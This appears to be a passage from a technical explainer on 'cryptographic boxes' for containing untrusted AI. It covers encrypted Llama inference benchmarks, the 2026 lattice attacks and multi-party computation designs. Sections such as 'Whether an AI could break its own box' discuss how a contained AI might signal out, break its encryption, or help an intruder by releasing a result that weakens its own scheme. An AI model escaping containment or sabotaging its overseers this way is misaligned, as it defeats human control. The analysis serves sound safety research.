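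Themis arranges the data so that the host can reuse a prepared piece for several parts of the prompt. It also keeps the attention scores in an order that softmax and the next multiplication can both use directly. The time for a typical layer fell from 60.9 to 11.1 seconds. One H100 took 366.4 seconds to run all 32 layers on 128 input tokens, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for the THOR method on the same hardware.

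*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on dividing the work among GPUs. Its compiler measures how long each operation and data transfer takes on a given machine, then searches for a good way to split the program. The encrypted program is the team's own version of an earlier system called Sylph. Its input is 128 private tokens preceded by two public ones, which help keep the model's internal values within a narrow range.

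| System | Measured by | One H100 | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR method | Fan and colleagues | 1,651.9 s | – |
| Cerium | Jayashankar and colleagues | 370 s | 62 s |
| Themis | Fan and colleagues | 366.4 s | – |
| TurboFHE | You and colleagues | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |

*Time to process a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens with Llama 3 8B. The systems use different polynomials and encryption settings, so the differences are not due to software speed alone.*

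TurboFHE ran only 3.7 times faster on eight GPUs than on one. Some steps have to wait for others, especially in softmax and normalisation, where bootstraps must run one after another. The GPUs also spend time exchanging data. The eight GPUs used about 202 GPU-seconds for work that one GPU did in 94.5 seconds.

### Generating an answer token by token

Processing the prompt produces only the first token of the answer. When generating later tokens, the model can reuse cached keys and values from earlier ones instead of recomputing them.

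A single token's 4,096 numbers would fill only an eighth of a ciphertext. Cachemir fills the rest with copies of them, so one multiplication can process several parts of a weight table at once. For a text of 512 tokens, the Cachemir paper estimates 1.61 minutes per token for Llama 3 8B on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. The later ROSETTA paper, which shares some authors with Cachemir, rebuilt Cachemir for comparison and estimated 8.16 minutes per token on the same type of GPU, against 5.18 for ROSETTA. Both papers timed the parts of the model separately and added up the times, so none of these figures comes from a complete run. At these speeds, a 200-token answer would take from just over five hours to about 27 hours.

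Cachemir also leaves out the choice of the next token. The user has to decrypt the model's scores, pick a token, encrypt it and send it back, so they must stay online throughout. In a cryptographic box, the key holder would have to do this, decrypting the scores for every token.

Kanpak and Unat built AR-HE, a system that runs the whole text-generation loop under encryption. From the encrypted scores, the host computes a list with a 1 in the position of the highest-scoring token and a 0 everywhere else. It multiplies this list by the table of token representations to get the chosen token's representation in encrypted form, then adds that to the text. The host does the same work whichever token is chosen, and the operators fix the number of tokens in advance. This is close to what a cryptographic box needs, because the model cannot leak information by stopping early.

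Encrypted inference is also slow. With GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, AR-HE took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds to generate each token on an H100. In some steps, the approximations changed which token scored highest. For Llama 3 8B with a text of only 32 tokens, Kanpak and Unat project about 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token. A faster library could probably reduce this considerably, since Cerium takes much less time per bootstrap.

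### How large the overhead is

The overhead depends on the unencrypted time used for comparison. An unencrypted run uses each of the 8 billion weights in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so 128 tokens take roughly 2 × 8 billion × 128 = 2 × 10¹² operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this takes about 5 milliseconds. TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds is about 18,500 times as long, and Themis's 366.4 seconds is about 72,000 times as long.

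This estimate assumes a well-tuned system that runs an H100 at a little under half its maximum speed. It ignores the attention scores, which add little for such a short prompt. An estimate based on memory speed is similar, because an H100 takes about 5 milliseconds to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights (8 billion at two bytes each). A single request can take longer in practice. Jayashankar and colleagues measured 30 milliseconds for the unencrypted model on one H100, which would make TurboFHE's overhead only a factor of about 3,000.

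Without encryption, an A100 needs about 8 milliseconds to read the weights once, so generating a token for a single user takes at least that long. Cachemir's 1.61 minutes is 12,000 times as long, and ROSETTA's 5.18 minutes is nearly 40,000 times as long. The true gap is wider because commercial services read the weights once for many users at the same time, which reduces the GPU time per token.

Encryption also increases memory use. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems*, calculate that sending 1,024 tokens from one GPU to another takes about 2 megabytes normally and 1.3 gigabytes under encryption, as 32 ciphertexts of about 40 megabytes each. Even unencrypted weights expand when the host converts them to the CKKS format. In Cerium, the converted weights for Llama 3 8B took up 112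 terabytes until its designers used repeating patterns in them to compress the total to 982 gigabytes.

### Encrypted data and encrypted weights

In Themis, the server holds the weights in readable form. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and protect only the prompt and everything computed from it. Cachemir and ROSETTA are designed to keep the weights secret from the user, but the server can still read them. All of these systems assume the server follows the protocol. That assumption is more reasonable for a cryptographic box, where the operators run their own computer and distrust only the program, than for a hospital that rents a computer.

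Readable weights would defeat the purpose of Christiano's box, which is to contain an untrusted AI. Anyone with access to the computer could copy the weights and run the AI without encryption. Christiano's security argument would also fail, because it requires that nobody can tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, and anyone who can read the weights can easily tell them apart.

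Using a language model simplifies one part of the design. Christiano's interpreter had to be able to run any program, which made it wasteful. A language model always performs the same operations in the same order, so the operators can reveal the architecture to the host and encrypt only the weights and data. The harmless program in the security argument is then a model with the same architecture but harmless weights.

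With encrypted weights, both sides of every matrix multiplication are encrypted. Themis's timings give a rough idea of how much slower this would be. In one layer, multiplying by the unencrypted weights took 5.3 seconds for about 28 billion products of individual numbers. The attention steps, where both sides are already encrypted, took 0.8 seconds for about 134 million products, or about 30 times as long per product. If multiplying by encrypted weights were equally slow, the whole prompt would take about an hour and a half instead of six minutes, and Themis's overhead would rise from 72,000 to about a million. This extrapolation is crude because the attention multiplications are small and may use the GPU inefficiently. A system designed for encrypted weights could do better.

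Memory would be another obstacle. Cerium compresses weights using patterns that encryption would hide. Even with a different weight in every position of every ciphertext, 8 billion weights would fill about 245,000 ciphertexts. At 40 megabytes each, they would take up nearly 10 terabytes, more than the memory of 100 H100s. Ciphertexts with fewer multiplications left are smaller, which would reduce the total somewhat.

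The operators of a box would also have to choose the polynomials. Fan and colleagues set the polynomials' ranges by running the unencrypted model on sample texts. The operators would have to do the same with an AI they do not trust before encrypting it. If a value later falls outside its range, the polynomial can return nonsense. Jayashankar and colleagues leave unusual and deliberately hostile inputs to future work. A model in a box could also produce out-of-range values itself, though this would most likely just ruin its own answer.

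A decrypted CKKS result still contains noise that can reveal the key. In the toy example, the sum had the ciphertext (8,541, 60,288) and decrypted to 501. Anyone who sees both can subtract 501 from 60,288 and divide the result, 59,787, by 8,541 to find the key, 7. Publishing only the rounded answer, 5, does not reveal the noise. Kanpak and Unat avoid the problem by never sending a decrypted result back to the server. The key holder of a box should likewise release only a verdict or a properly rounded answer, because whoever runs the computer also has the ciphertexts.

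### The cost argument against boxing

The LessWrong critique's estimate of a thousand- to million-fold slowdown is about right. The measured systems run about 3,000 to 72,000 times slower with unencrypted weights, and encrypting the weights could raise the slowdown towards a million. The critique also gives a time of nine seconds for multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers, which is misleading for a neural network because one CKKS multiplication on a GPU takes less than a millisecond and handles thousands of numbers at once, although the results are approximate.

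The critique's formula is wrong for these systems. It estimates the amount of computation homomorphic encryption needs, including bootstrapping, as roughly λ⁴ · 2^L, where λ is a measure of security and L is the depth of the computation, meaning the number of operations that must be done in sequence. Each additional step would double the amount of computation. The Themis run took six minutes, although the polynomials for its nonlinear functions alone have a combined depth of 1,290 multiplications. At that depth, the formula's 2^L factor would be a number with 389 digits.

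Without rescaling, the number of digits in the scale would double each time the host squares a number, and so would grow exponentially with the depth of the computation. Rescaling prevents this, and bootstrapping lets the host continue indefinitely without the compute per operation rising. The total compute then grows with the number of operations, not exponentially with depth.

Kanpak and Unat worked out a formula for the number of bootstraps that shows this directly. In simplified form, a token costs

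a · L · C · n + b · L · C + c

bootstraps, where L now stands for the number of layers, n for the length of the text in tokens, C for the number of ciphertexts set aside for the text, and a, b and c for constants that depend on the design. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the cost. The formula matched the count in all 20 steps that they measured, including steps of GPT-2 small, although they had derived it from a different model. Later improvements cut the bootstraps for one GPT-2 token from 11,751 to 1,072, mostly by adding a cache.

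The critique argues that specialised chips cannot remove the overhead because encryption itself multiplies the data and the operations. The evidence so far supports this. Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs with three published designs for homomorphic encryption chips. The GPUs roughly matched CraterLake, were 2.3 times slower than ARK, and were 4.4 times slower than Cinnamon, an eight-chip design. The chip figures come from simulations of smaller programs. Jayashankar and colleagues say the designs could not run Llama 3 8B at all, because they cannot load data from outside their own memory as the program needs it. Even if a chip made Llama 4.4 times faster, an overhead of 18,500 would only fall to about 4,200.

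Better software has made more difference. An earlier system, NEXUS, would have taken an estimated 13,271 seconds to process the 128-token prompt on four A100s, based on timings of its separate parts. Cerium took 155 seconds, also on four A100s, which is about 86 times faster. The critique did not account for gains of this size, but a comparable gain on top of TurboFHE would still leave an overhead factor of about 200.

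Its case is strongest on training, which takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take a single H100 about 57 years at the speed assumed above. With TurboFHE's overhead, it would take about a million years, or ten years on 100,000 GPUs, not counting the added time from encrypting the weights. None of these systems trains a model under encryption, and Christiano's original design does not require it, since the operators can encrypt a finished model.

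Companies probably wouldn't pay to contain a model with encryption for everyday use, but they might for a single question whose answer is worth a great deal. At Cachemir's speed, Llama 3 8B would take 11 days to produce an answer of 10,000 tokens on one A100, which would cost about $540 if the GPU costs $2 an hour. Encrypting the weights or using a larger model would increase both the time and the cost. If the time rose in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take several years, and extra GPUs could only partly shorten this. Many of the largest models reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token. They would lose this saving under encryption, because the host would have to compute with all the weights to avoid learning which ones a token needs.

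## The lattice attacks of 2026 and what they mean for homomorphic encryption

A cryptographic box works only if a certain mathematical problem is hard, and nobody has proved that it is. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that solves very large cases of some versions of this problem much faster than cryptographers had expected. The algorithm is far too slow to break any encryption now in use, but its advantage grows with key length, and homomorphic encryption uses very long keys.

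### Equations with errors

Cryptographers call the problem learning with errors (LWE). Ngo, in *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli*, gives a small example in which counting restarts from zero after 10. The task is to find two secret numbers, s₁ and s₂, from three equations whose right-hand sides may each be slightly wrong:

5s₁ + 2s₂ ≈ 6
s₁ − 3s₂ ≈ 4
4s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 6

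The secret numbers are 2 and 3. They make the left-hand sides 5, 4 and 7, so the errors are 1, 0 and −1. With so few equations, the pair 3 and 7 also fits. Real systems have enough equations to rule out every pair but the true one.

Without the errors, anyone could subtract multiples of one equation from another until only one unknown was left. The errors prevent this because each subtraction also multiplies and adds them, and they soon become large enough to hide the answer. An attacker can still try all 121 pairs in this example, but not all the combinations of values for several hundred unknowns.

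The problem also has a geometric form. The possible left-hand sides form a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with one dimension per equation. The right-hand sides give a point slightly off the grid, and the attacker has to find the grid point nearest to it. This is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds.

All practical FHE schemes depend on lattice problems, according to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Post-Quantum Cryptography*, an article by Zama, which develops FHE software. In CKKS, the scheme used in the encrypted Llama runs, the unknowns are the 65,536 numbers in the key, and the errors are the noise in each ciphertext.

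### Structured lattices

In plain LWE, every equation has its own random coefficients, so 65,536 equations in 65,536 unknowns have 4.3 billion coefficients. Ring-LWE, the version that CKKS uses, generates all of them from a single row. Each new row is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. For example, (5, 2, 7, 1) is followed by (−1, 5, 2, 7), then (−7, −1, 5, 2), then (−2, −7, −1, 5). The length of the row is the ring degree, n.

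This pattern saves time as well as space. Multiplying by the whole table takes about n log n steps instead of n², according to Stealth Cloud's *Lattice-Based Cryptography*. For CKKS, that means roughly a million steps instead of 4.3 billion. The pattern also lets CKKS pack 32,768 numbers into one ciphertext.

Lattices with such a pattern are called structured. ML-KEM, the main US standard for key exchange that should resist quantum computers, uses a compromise called Module-LWE, which puts several small blocks of this kind side by side. The number of blocks is called the rank, k, and Ring-LWE has only one.

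The pattern in a structured lattice that helps the user might also help an attacker. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that until November, the most practical attacks ignored this pattern and treated structured lattices like any others. Claude's algorithm uses the pattern.

### What the new algorithm can do

Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank k. For a fixed rank, this is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial.

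For the simplest function of this type, n^(log₂ n), the time grows slowly, from 2^64 steps at n = 256 to 2^256 at n = 65,536. An exponential attack taking 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^65,536 over the same range.

The actual algorithm has a much larger exponent than this example. CIRG used AI models to optimise it and estimate how many operations it would need to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks on these standards need far fewer operations, though still far more than anyone can perform. The algorithm also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. Even with one, it would run for longer than the life of the galaxy, according to *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), a post by the internet infrastructure company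 Cloudflare.

Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, or unstructured lattices with quantum computers. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG considers all this meaningful evidence in their favour, although failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists.

Similar claims had proved wrong before. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for LWE that turned out to contain an error. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes another claim, from August 2026, in which three cryptographers soon showed that the algorithm could not work. This time, three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

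The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard problems for quantum computers. Three days later, the standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. Both can be right, because Aaronson was writing about how the difficulty grows with n, while NIST's standards use fixed, fairly small values of n. In a later update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson added that the computation required is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the practical effect may depend on whether anyone can improve the dependence on rank. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break.

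Other recent attacks on structured lattices do not need a quantum computer. CIRG mentions them in a footnote as separate work that builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. These attacks are "slightly subexponential", meaning the exponent in their running time grows a little more slowly than the size of the problem. This is a much smaller gain than Claude's algorithm offers, and CIRG does not estimate its effect at practical sizes.

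AI models had already shown that they could do serious cryptanalysis. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, working with a human researcher, found an unexpected symmetry in the lattice behind HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. CyberScoop reported that the resulting attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so its keys would have to double in size. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model did most of the research, while people set the direction and checked the results. No production system was affected, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

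### Why long keys matter for FHE

CIRG's cost estimate covers ML-KEM and ML-DSA but not CKKS, so the consequences for FHE are inferred from the formula. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, recommends, more generally, choosing parameter sizes that can withstand AI's improvements in cryptanalysis (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

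This may be harder for FHE. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gets stronger by adding blocks, which makes the new algorithm less effective. The CKKS systems for language models use a single block with n around 65,536, and the algorithm's advantage over an exponential attack grows with n.

FHE has to leave room for many multiplications, so the range of its numbers is enormous compared with the noise. A wide range makes the equations easier to solve, and designers compensate by adding unknowns, which is why the keys are so long. The lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert discussed a related weakness in *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever recorded before the November results. As he remembered it, Chen claimed in 2024 to have an algorithm that broke the settings advanced schemes need, but perhaps not those of basic encryption. He did not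 think the difference mattered much, because if the approach had worked, people would soon have extended it to basic encryption.

Longer keys still slow the new algorithm, but less than designers would have expected. Going from n = 256 to n = 65,536 would multiply the exponent by 256 for an attack that was exponential in n. For the new algorithm, it multiplies the exponent by only four, because log n doubles, so CIRG's 2^1000 becomes 2^4000. The lower rank of Ring-LWE would reduce that figure by an unknown amount, and the wide range of CKKS numbers might reduce it further. Designers usually aim for attacks to require about 2^128 operations, so the figure would have to fall very far to matter.

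The November results do not lead to a practical attack on FHE, but they weaken the usual remedy of increasing n. If a quantum attack of this type ever became practical, doubling n from 65,536 would increase the attack's exponent by only about 13%.

Encrypted data that must stay secret for decades are at more risk than data that soon lose their value. Someone could copy a hospital's encrypted patient records now and wait for better algorithms and a quantum computer. They could also keep a copy of an encrypted AI and wait, even if the box's operators deleted theirs.

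### Whether an AI could break its own box

The attacks of 2026 are for an outside party who can read the ciphertexts or the public key. An AI inside a cryptographic box can read neither, so the attacks don't show that a sufficiently clever AI could break the encryption from inside, which is an old objection to such boxes. They seem to support that objection because AI models are now finding weaknesses that human experts had missed.

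Even if the AI worked out a perfect method for solving Ring-LWE, it would have nothing to decrypt unless the operators had given it the public key or copies of its own ciphertexts. It handles only its own data, which it sees as ordinary numbers rather than ciphertexts.

Even if the AI learned the secret key, it would still have to get a message out. The encryption is randomised, so the AI cannot predict what its data look like to someone watching the machine.

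Christiano's security argument is that an observer who could detect a signal from the AI could use that signal to break the encryption, with little more computation than the run itself. At the speed assumed in the Llama estimates, 100,000 H100s perform about 2^90 operations in a year. If breaking the encryption really takes 2^128 operations, about 270 billion times as many, the AI cannot reliably signal during such a run, however clever it is.

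The observer's attack would also run on ordinary computers. So if neither the host nor the observer has a large quantum computer, the argument only requires Ring-LWE to be hard for ordinary computers, and Claude's quantum algorithm does not affect it. The subexponential attacks are much less dramatic but could matter more, because they work on ordinary computers.

A clever AI might discover a fast way to break the encryption that nobody outside knows. That alone would not let the AI out, since it would still lack the ciphertexts and a way to control them, but the operators' proof that it cannot signal would no longer hold.

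The greater danger is that an intruder outside the box could copy the ciphertexts and, with a good enough attack, recover the AI's weights and run it anywhere. The intruder might be another AI. The AI in the box could even help, if the operators asked it for new results in cryptography and released one that weakened their own scheme. A test that checked only whether the result's proof was valid would not catch this.

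### The price of unstructured lattices

Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices, which he had long thought safer, though they require larger keys. CIRG recommends that standards bodies approve a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient, and that users combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Combining schemes is simple when two computers only need to agree on a key, but much harder in FHE, where the host has to compute on the ciphertexts.

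Giving up the ring structure would greatly increase FHE's overhead. A CKKS ciphertext uses two lists of 65,536 numbers to encrypt 32,768 values, or four numbers per value. With a key of the same length and no ring structure, a simple ciphertext uses 65,537 numbers to encrypt one value. The evaluation key, which the host needs for multiplication, would grow even more. It has to cover the product of every pair of numbers in the secret key, about 2.1 billion pairs, each encrypted separately. If each number took as much space as in current systems, the evaluation key would fill roughly 40 petabytes. Better designs could reduce the overhead, but it would still be far above that of the Llama runs.

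A compromise would be to use more blocks, as ML-KEM does, for example by dividing the key's 65,536 numbers into 16 blocks of 4,096. This would raise the rank, and since the new algorithm's running time rises steeply with rank, the attack should be much slower. A ciphertext would then need about 34 numbers for each number it hides, 8.5 times as many as now, and multiplication would need more evaluation keys. The scheme would still depend on a structured lattice and on the assumption that nobody finds a better way to attack higher ranks. A box that split the AI into secret shares held by several computers could avoid hardness assumptions altogether.

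## Splitting an untrusted AI among several computers: Terrisse's 2026 proposal

In July 2026, Lysandre Terrisse, who has worked on cryptographic boxes since 2023, proposed building one without homomorphic encryption. The operators would split the AI into secret shares and give them to three computers, which would run it together by multi-party computation (MPC). One computer's shares are random numbers, and someone who had only those could learn nothing about the AI, even with unlimited computing power. The scheme doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard, so the lattice attacks of 2026 don't affect it. The operators have to trust that no one will pool the computers' shares.

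In the 1980s, two groups independently worked out the mathematics: Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson, and David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård. Terrisse applied it to AI containment and wrote a program to demonstrate it.

Terrisse's earlier plan needed a quantum computer and used a homomorphic encryption scheme by Min Liang that was supposed to provide perfect secrecy and slow computation by at most a factor of three. Within four months Terrisse found that the scheme leaks information, and explained the flaw in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*. One of the scheme's basic operations flips a hidden bit if another hidden bit is 1. The ciphertext changed only when the hidden data did, so the host could compare the ciphertext before and after the operation to learn whether the other bit was 1. Terrisse repaired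 the scheme for a limited set of quantum operations, but these are not enough to run every program.

### Adding and multiplying with shares

Suppose the secrets are 5 and 4, and counting restarts from zero after 100. To split the 5, the operators draw a straight line that has height 5 at position 0 and a random slope. If the slope is 2, the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 7, 9 and 11, and each computer receives one of these. Computer 1 can't work out the secret from its 7, because the line could start at 5 with slope 2, at 6 with slope 1, or at any other number, and every slope is equally likely. Any two computers can combine their heights to find the line and recover the 5. The operators split the 4 in the same way, with a slope of 1, into 5, 6 and 7.

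To add the secrets, each computer adds its own two shares. The results, 12, 15 and 18, lie on a line that starts at 9. The computers don't have to exchange any messages.

If each computer multiplies its two shares instead, the results are 35, 54 and 77. These lie on the curve (5 + 2x)(4 + x) = 20 + 13x + 2x², which starts at the correct product, 20. But this is a parabola, and it takes three points to find where a parabola starts. Multiplying by another shared number would give a cubic curve, which takes four points, and there are only three computers. They therefore have to get back to a straight line, in three steps:

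1. Each computer picks a random number, here 2, 5 and 3. It splits this number twice, once along a random parabola and once along a random line, and sends the others their shares. By adding up what they receive, the computers obtain both kinds of shares of the total, 10, which none of them knows.
2. Each computer adds its parabola share of the 10 to its product and announces the result. From the three announced numbers, everyone can work out 20 + 10 = 30. This does not reveal the 20, because nobody knows the 10.
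3. Each computer subtracts its line share of the 10 from 30. The results lie on a line that starts at 20.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Height at position 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 7 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Second secret | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Sum | 12 | 15 | 18 | 9 |
| Product, on a parabola | 35 | 54 | 77 | 20 |
| Random total, on a parabola | 12 | 16 | 22 | 10 |
| Product plus random total (announced) | 47 | 70 | 99 | 30 |
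| Random total, on a line | 14 | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| 30 minus random total | 16 | 12 | 8 | 20 |

*The height of a parabola at position 0 is three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third.*

The computers can prepare the random numbers before the AI runs, but they can't make the announcements until they have the products. Multiplication therefore needs a round of communication during the run. Addition and multiplication are enough for any program, since any computation on bits can be built from them.

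### Why two computers are not enough

Suppose two computers each hold a secret bit and must compute the product, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. If a computer holds a 0, the product is 0 whatever the other bit is, so that computer must not learn the other bit. Since the second computer might hold a 0, any opening message from the first must be equally likely whether the first computer's bit is 0 or 1. The same is true of the reply and every later message. Any given conversation is then equally likely for every pair of bits, so the computers cannot use it to work out the product.

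Two computers can multiply if they send each other encrypted messages, but an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt those messages. In the unbreakable version, two computers can only add. Terrisse had already encountered this limit in a related setting. A brute-force search for functions that two helpers could compute on an encrypted pair of bits without communicating found only those built from addition.

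With more computers, the operators can use curves of higher degree (a line has degree 1, a parabola 2). A curve of degree t hides its starting point from any t computers. The product of two such curves has degree 2t, so the computers need 2t + 1 points, one from each, to find where it starts. Three computers can therefore protect a secret against one curious computer, and seven can protect it against three. The curious computers must number fewer than half.

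### What the box guarantees

Terrisse applies Christiano's security argument to each of the three computers. If computer 2's behavior depended on which program was running, an observer could learn something about the program from computer 2's shares, but those shares contain no information about it. The chance of any given effect is therefore exactly the same for a dangerous AI as for a harmless program, whereas with homomorphic encryption it is only almost the same.

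But this holds only for each computer on its own. A receiver that picks up traces of two computers could in principle combine the traces, and the argument does not rule out a signal in the combination. Even computers without a network connection can leak information physically, so Terrisse recommends isolating them and keeping them at least a kilometre apart.

The links between the computers also need protection, because the messages contain shares. Ordinary encryption would make the box's security depend again on a problem being hard to solve, though not necessarily one about lattices. A one-time pad, a list of random numbers as long as the messages, would keep the secrecy perfect, but the operators would have to deliver many random numbers in advance.

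Terrisse does not claim that such a box could reliably hold a superintelligence. Terrisse wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to get out of the earlier quantum version would have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved the design.

### The demonstrations

Terrisse's program runs cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Rule 60, which needs only additions, ran on a row of 256 cells at about 133,000 steps a second. Rule 110, which also needs multiplications, ran at about 4,000. In the Game of Life, which uses a two-dimensional grid, a large pattern called Breeder 1 ran at about one step a second, about a third of its speed without protection. With a suitable starting pattern and enough space, Rule 110 and the Game of Life can each carry out any computation, so in principle they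 could run an AI.

The three "computers" in the demonstrations were separate lists in one machine's memory, and all of them followed the protocol. The demonstrations show that the arithmetic works and that its overhead can be modest. They do not test the effect of a network, a dishonest computer or physical leakage.

### The cost for a language model

Terrisse argues that MPC slows a program down only by a constant factor, because each addition or multiplication becomes a fixed number of operations. This is correct if the number of computers is fixed. But homomorphic encryption with bootstrapping also slows a program down by a constant factor, so which is faster depends on the size of each factor.

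Matrix multiplication suits MPC because the computers can add up thousands of products before converting the result back to a straight line. A row of 4,096 products therefore requires one announcement from each computer instead of 4,096. The nonlinear functions take more work because they involve comparisons, and a computer cannot determine which of two numbers is larger from its shares alone.

In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model with 7 billion weights, on three servers. They split both the weights and the user's question among the servers, which is close to what a cryptographic box needs. They wrote each secret as the sum of three random pieces and gave each server a different pair of pieces, so any two servers could recover it.

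PUMA's servers approximate GELU with 0 for inputs below −4, the input itself above 3, and two polynomials in between. Because the range must stay hidden from the servers, they compute every version and multiply each by a hidden 1 or 0. They approximate the exponentials in softmax with (1 + x/32)^32, which takes only five squarings. At x = −1 this gives 0.362, close to the true value of 0.368.

PUMA took 200 seconds to produce one token from an 8-token prompt, and the servers exchanged 1.8 gigabytes of data. A second token took another 164 seconds and 2.1 gigabytes. The servers had no GPUs, but they were close together, with a network round trip of 0.1 milliseconds.

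*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) used two servers with one GPU each and function secret sharing, which splits a function instead of a number. The servers publish the input plus a random mask. Each then applies its own piece of the function to the published number and gets a share of the answer without sending another message. FuseFSS took 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 12.5 seconds for Sigma, the best earlier system of this kind.

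| System | Measured by | Model and input | Computers | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Dong and colleagues | GPT-2, 32 tokens | 3 | 15.5 s | 3.8 GB |
| PUMA | Dong and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | 3 | 200 s | 1.8 GB |
| FuseFSS | Ma and colleagues | GPT-2, 128 tokens | 2 and a dealer | 1.1 s | 0.8 GB |
| FuseFSS | Ma and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 128 tokens | 2 and a dealer | 5.1 s | 3.9 GB |
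| FuseFSS | Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 64 tokens | 2 and a dealer | 10.6 s | – |

*Time and data for producing one token. Both systems assume that every computer follows the protocol and that at most one is curious. The FuseFSS data are for each server and leave out material prepared in advance.*

Without MPC, one of these GPUs could probably process the 64 tokens in about 10 milliseconds, the time it takes to read 16 gigabytes of weights from memory. The overhead is therefore a factor of about a thousand, compared with three for the Game of Life. MPC cannot easily use a GPU's special circuits for fast, low-precision arithmetic because shares have to be exact.

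Terrisse also says that MPC is orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption. Based on how the FuseFSS times grow, a 128-token prompt would take about 17 seconds. The fastest homomorphic run took 94.5 seconds on one H100, which is only five or six times as long. The gap is probably much wider if the weights have to be secret, because encrypting them could push the homomorphic overhead towards a factor of a million.

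FuseFSS is also less similar to Terrisse's box than its speed suggests. It assumes the weights are public unless stated otherwise, though its method also works with secret weights. Its secrecy holds only against observers with limited computing power, so it lacks the perfect secrecy that motivated Terrisse's proposal. It also needs a third party, the dealer, to prepare the masks and the pieces of each function. A dealer who also saw the published numbers could remove the masks and read everything. The box's operators could act as the dealer, since they already have the AI, but they would have to keep the dealer's machine isolated from the run.

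The dealer's material for the 64-token run took 6.6 seconds to generate and filled 160 gigabytes. The servers can use each mask only once. If they hid two numbers with the same mask and published the results as 30 and 34, anyone could tell that the original numbers differed by 4. The material grows by about 1.6 gigabytes per token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens would need at least 16 terabytes.

For long answers, the computers would also have to keep the model's earlier keys and values in protected form. *CryptoGen* (2026) does this with an encrypted cache, so the time grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids attention by using Mamba, a type of model that carries a running summary of the text from token to token. It combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, and processed 2,048 tokens with a 12-layer Mamba model in 77.3 minutes on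 one A100. Of the 19 earlier systems in the paper's comparison, 11 had no run longer than 128 tokens.

Some models use only some of their weights for each token, and MPC, like homomorphic encryption, has to hide which ones. *SecMoE* (2026), a two-party system for such models, sends 1.8 to 29.8 times less data than two earlier systems. The amount it sends still grows almost in proportion to the number of interchangeable blocks of weights, so a protected model keeps only part of the saving from using only some of them for each token.

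Some faster systems protect less. In Nillion's *Fission*, a group of computers does the matrix multiplications on shares, and separate machines compute the nonlinear functions on readable numbers. In a cryptographic box, those separate machines would handle the AI's own values, so the argument that the AI cannot signal would not apply to them. The design may be acceptable when the aim is only to protect a private question. Other systems shuffle the numbers or add noise to them, but *Hidden No More* describes an attack that recovers users' inputs despite several such defences.

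### Distance and delay

A message travelling at the speed of light takes about 3.3 microseconds to cover a kilometre. Terrisse calculates a delay of about 0.05 seconds between opposite sides of the Earth. Real cables go around the planet, and light travels through them at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a round trip would take about 0.2 seconds.

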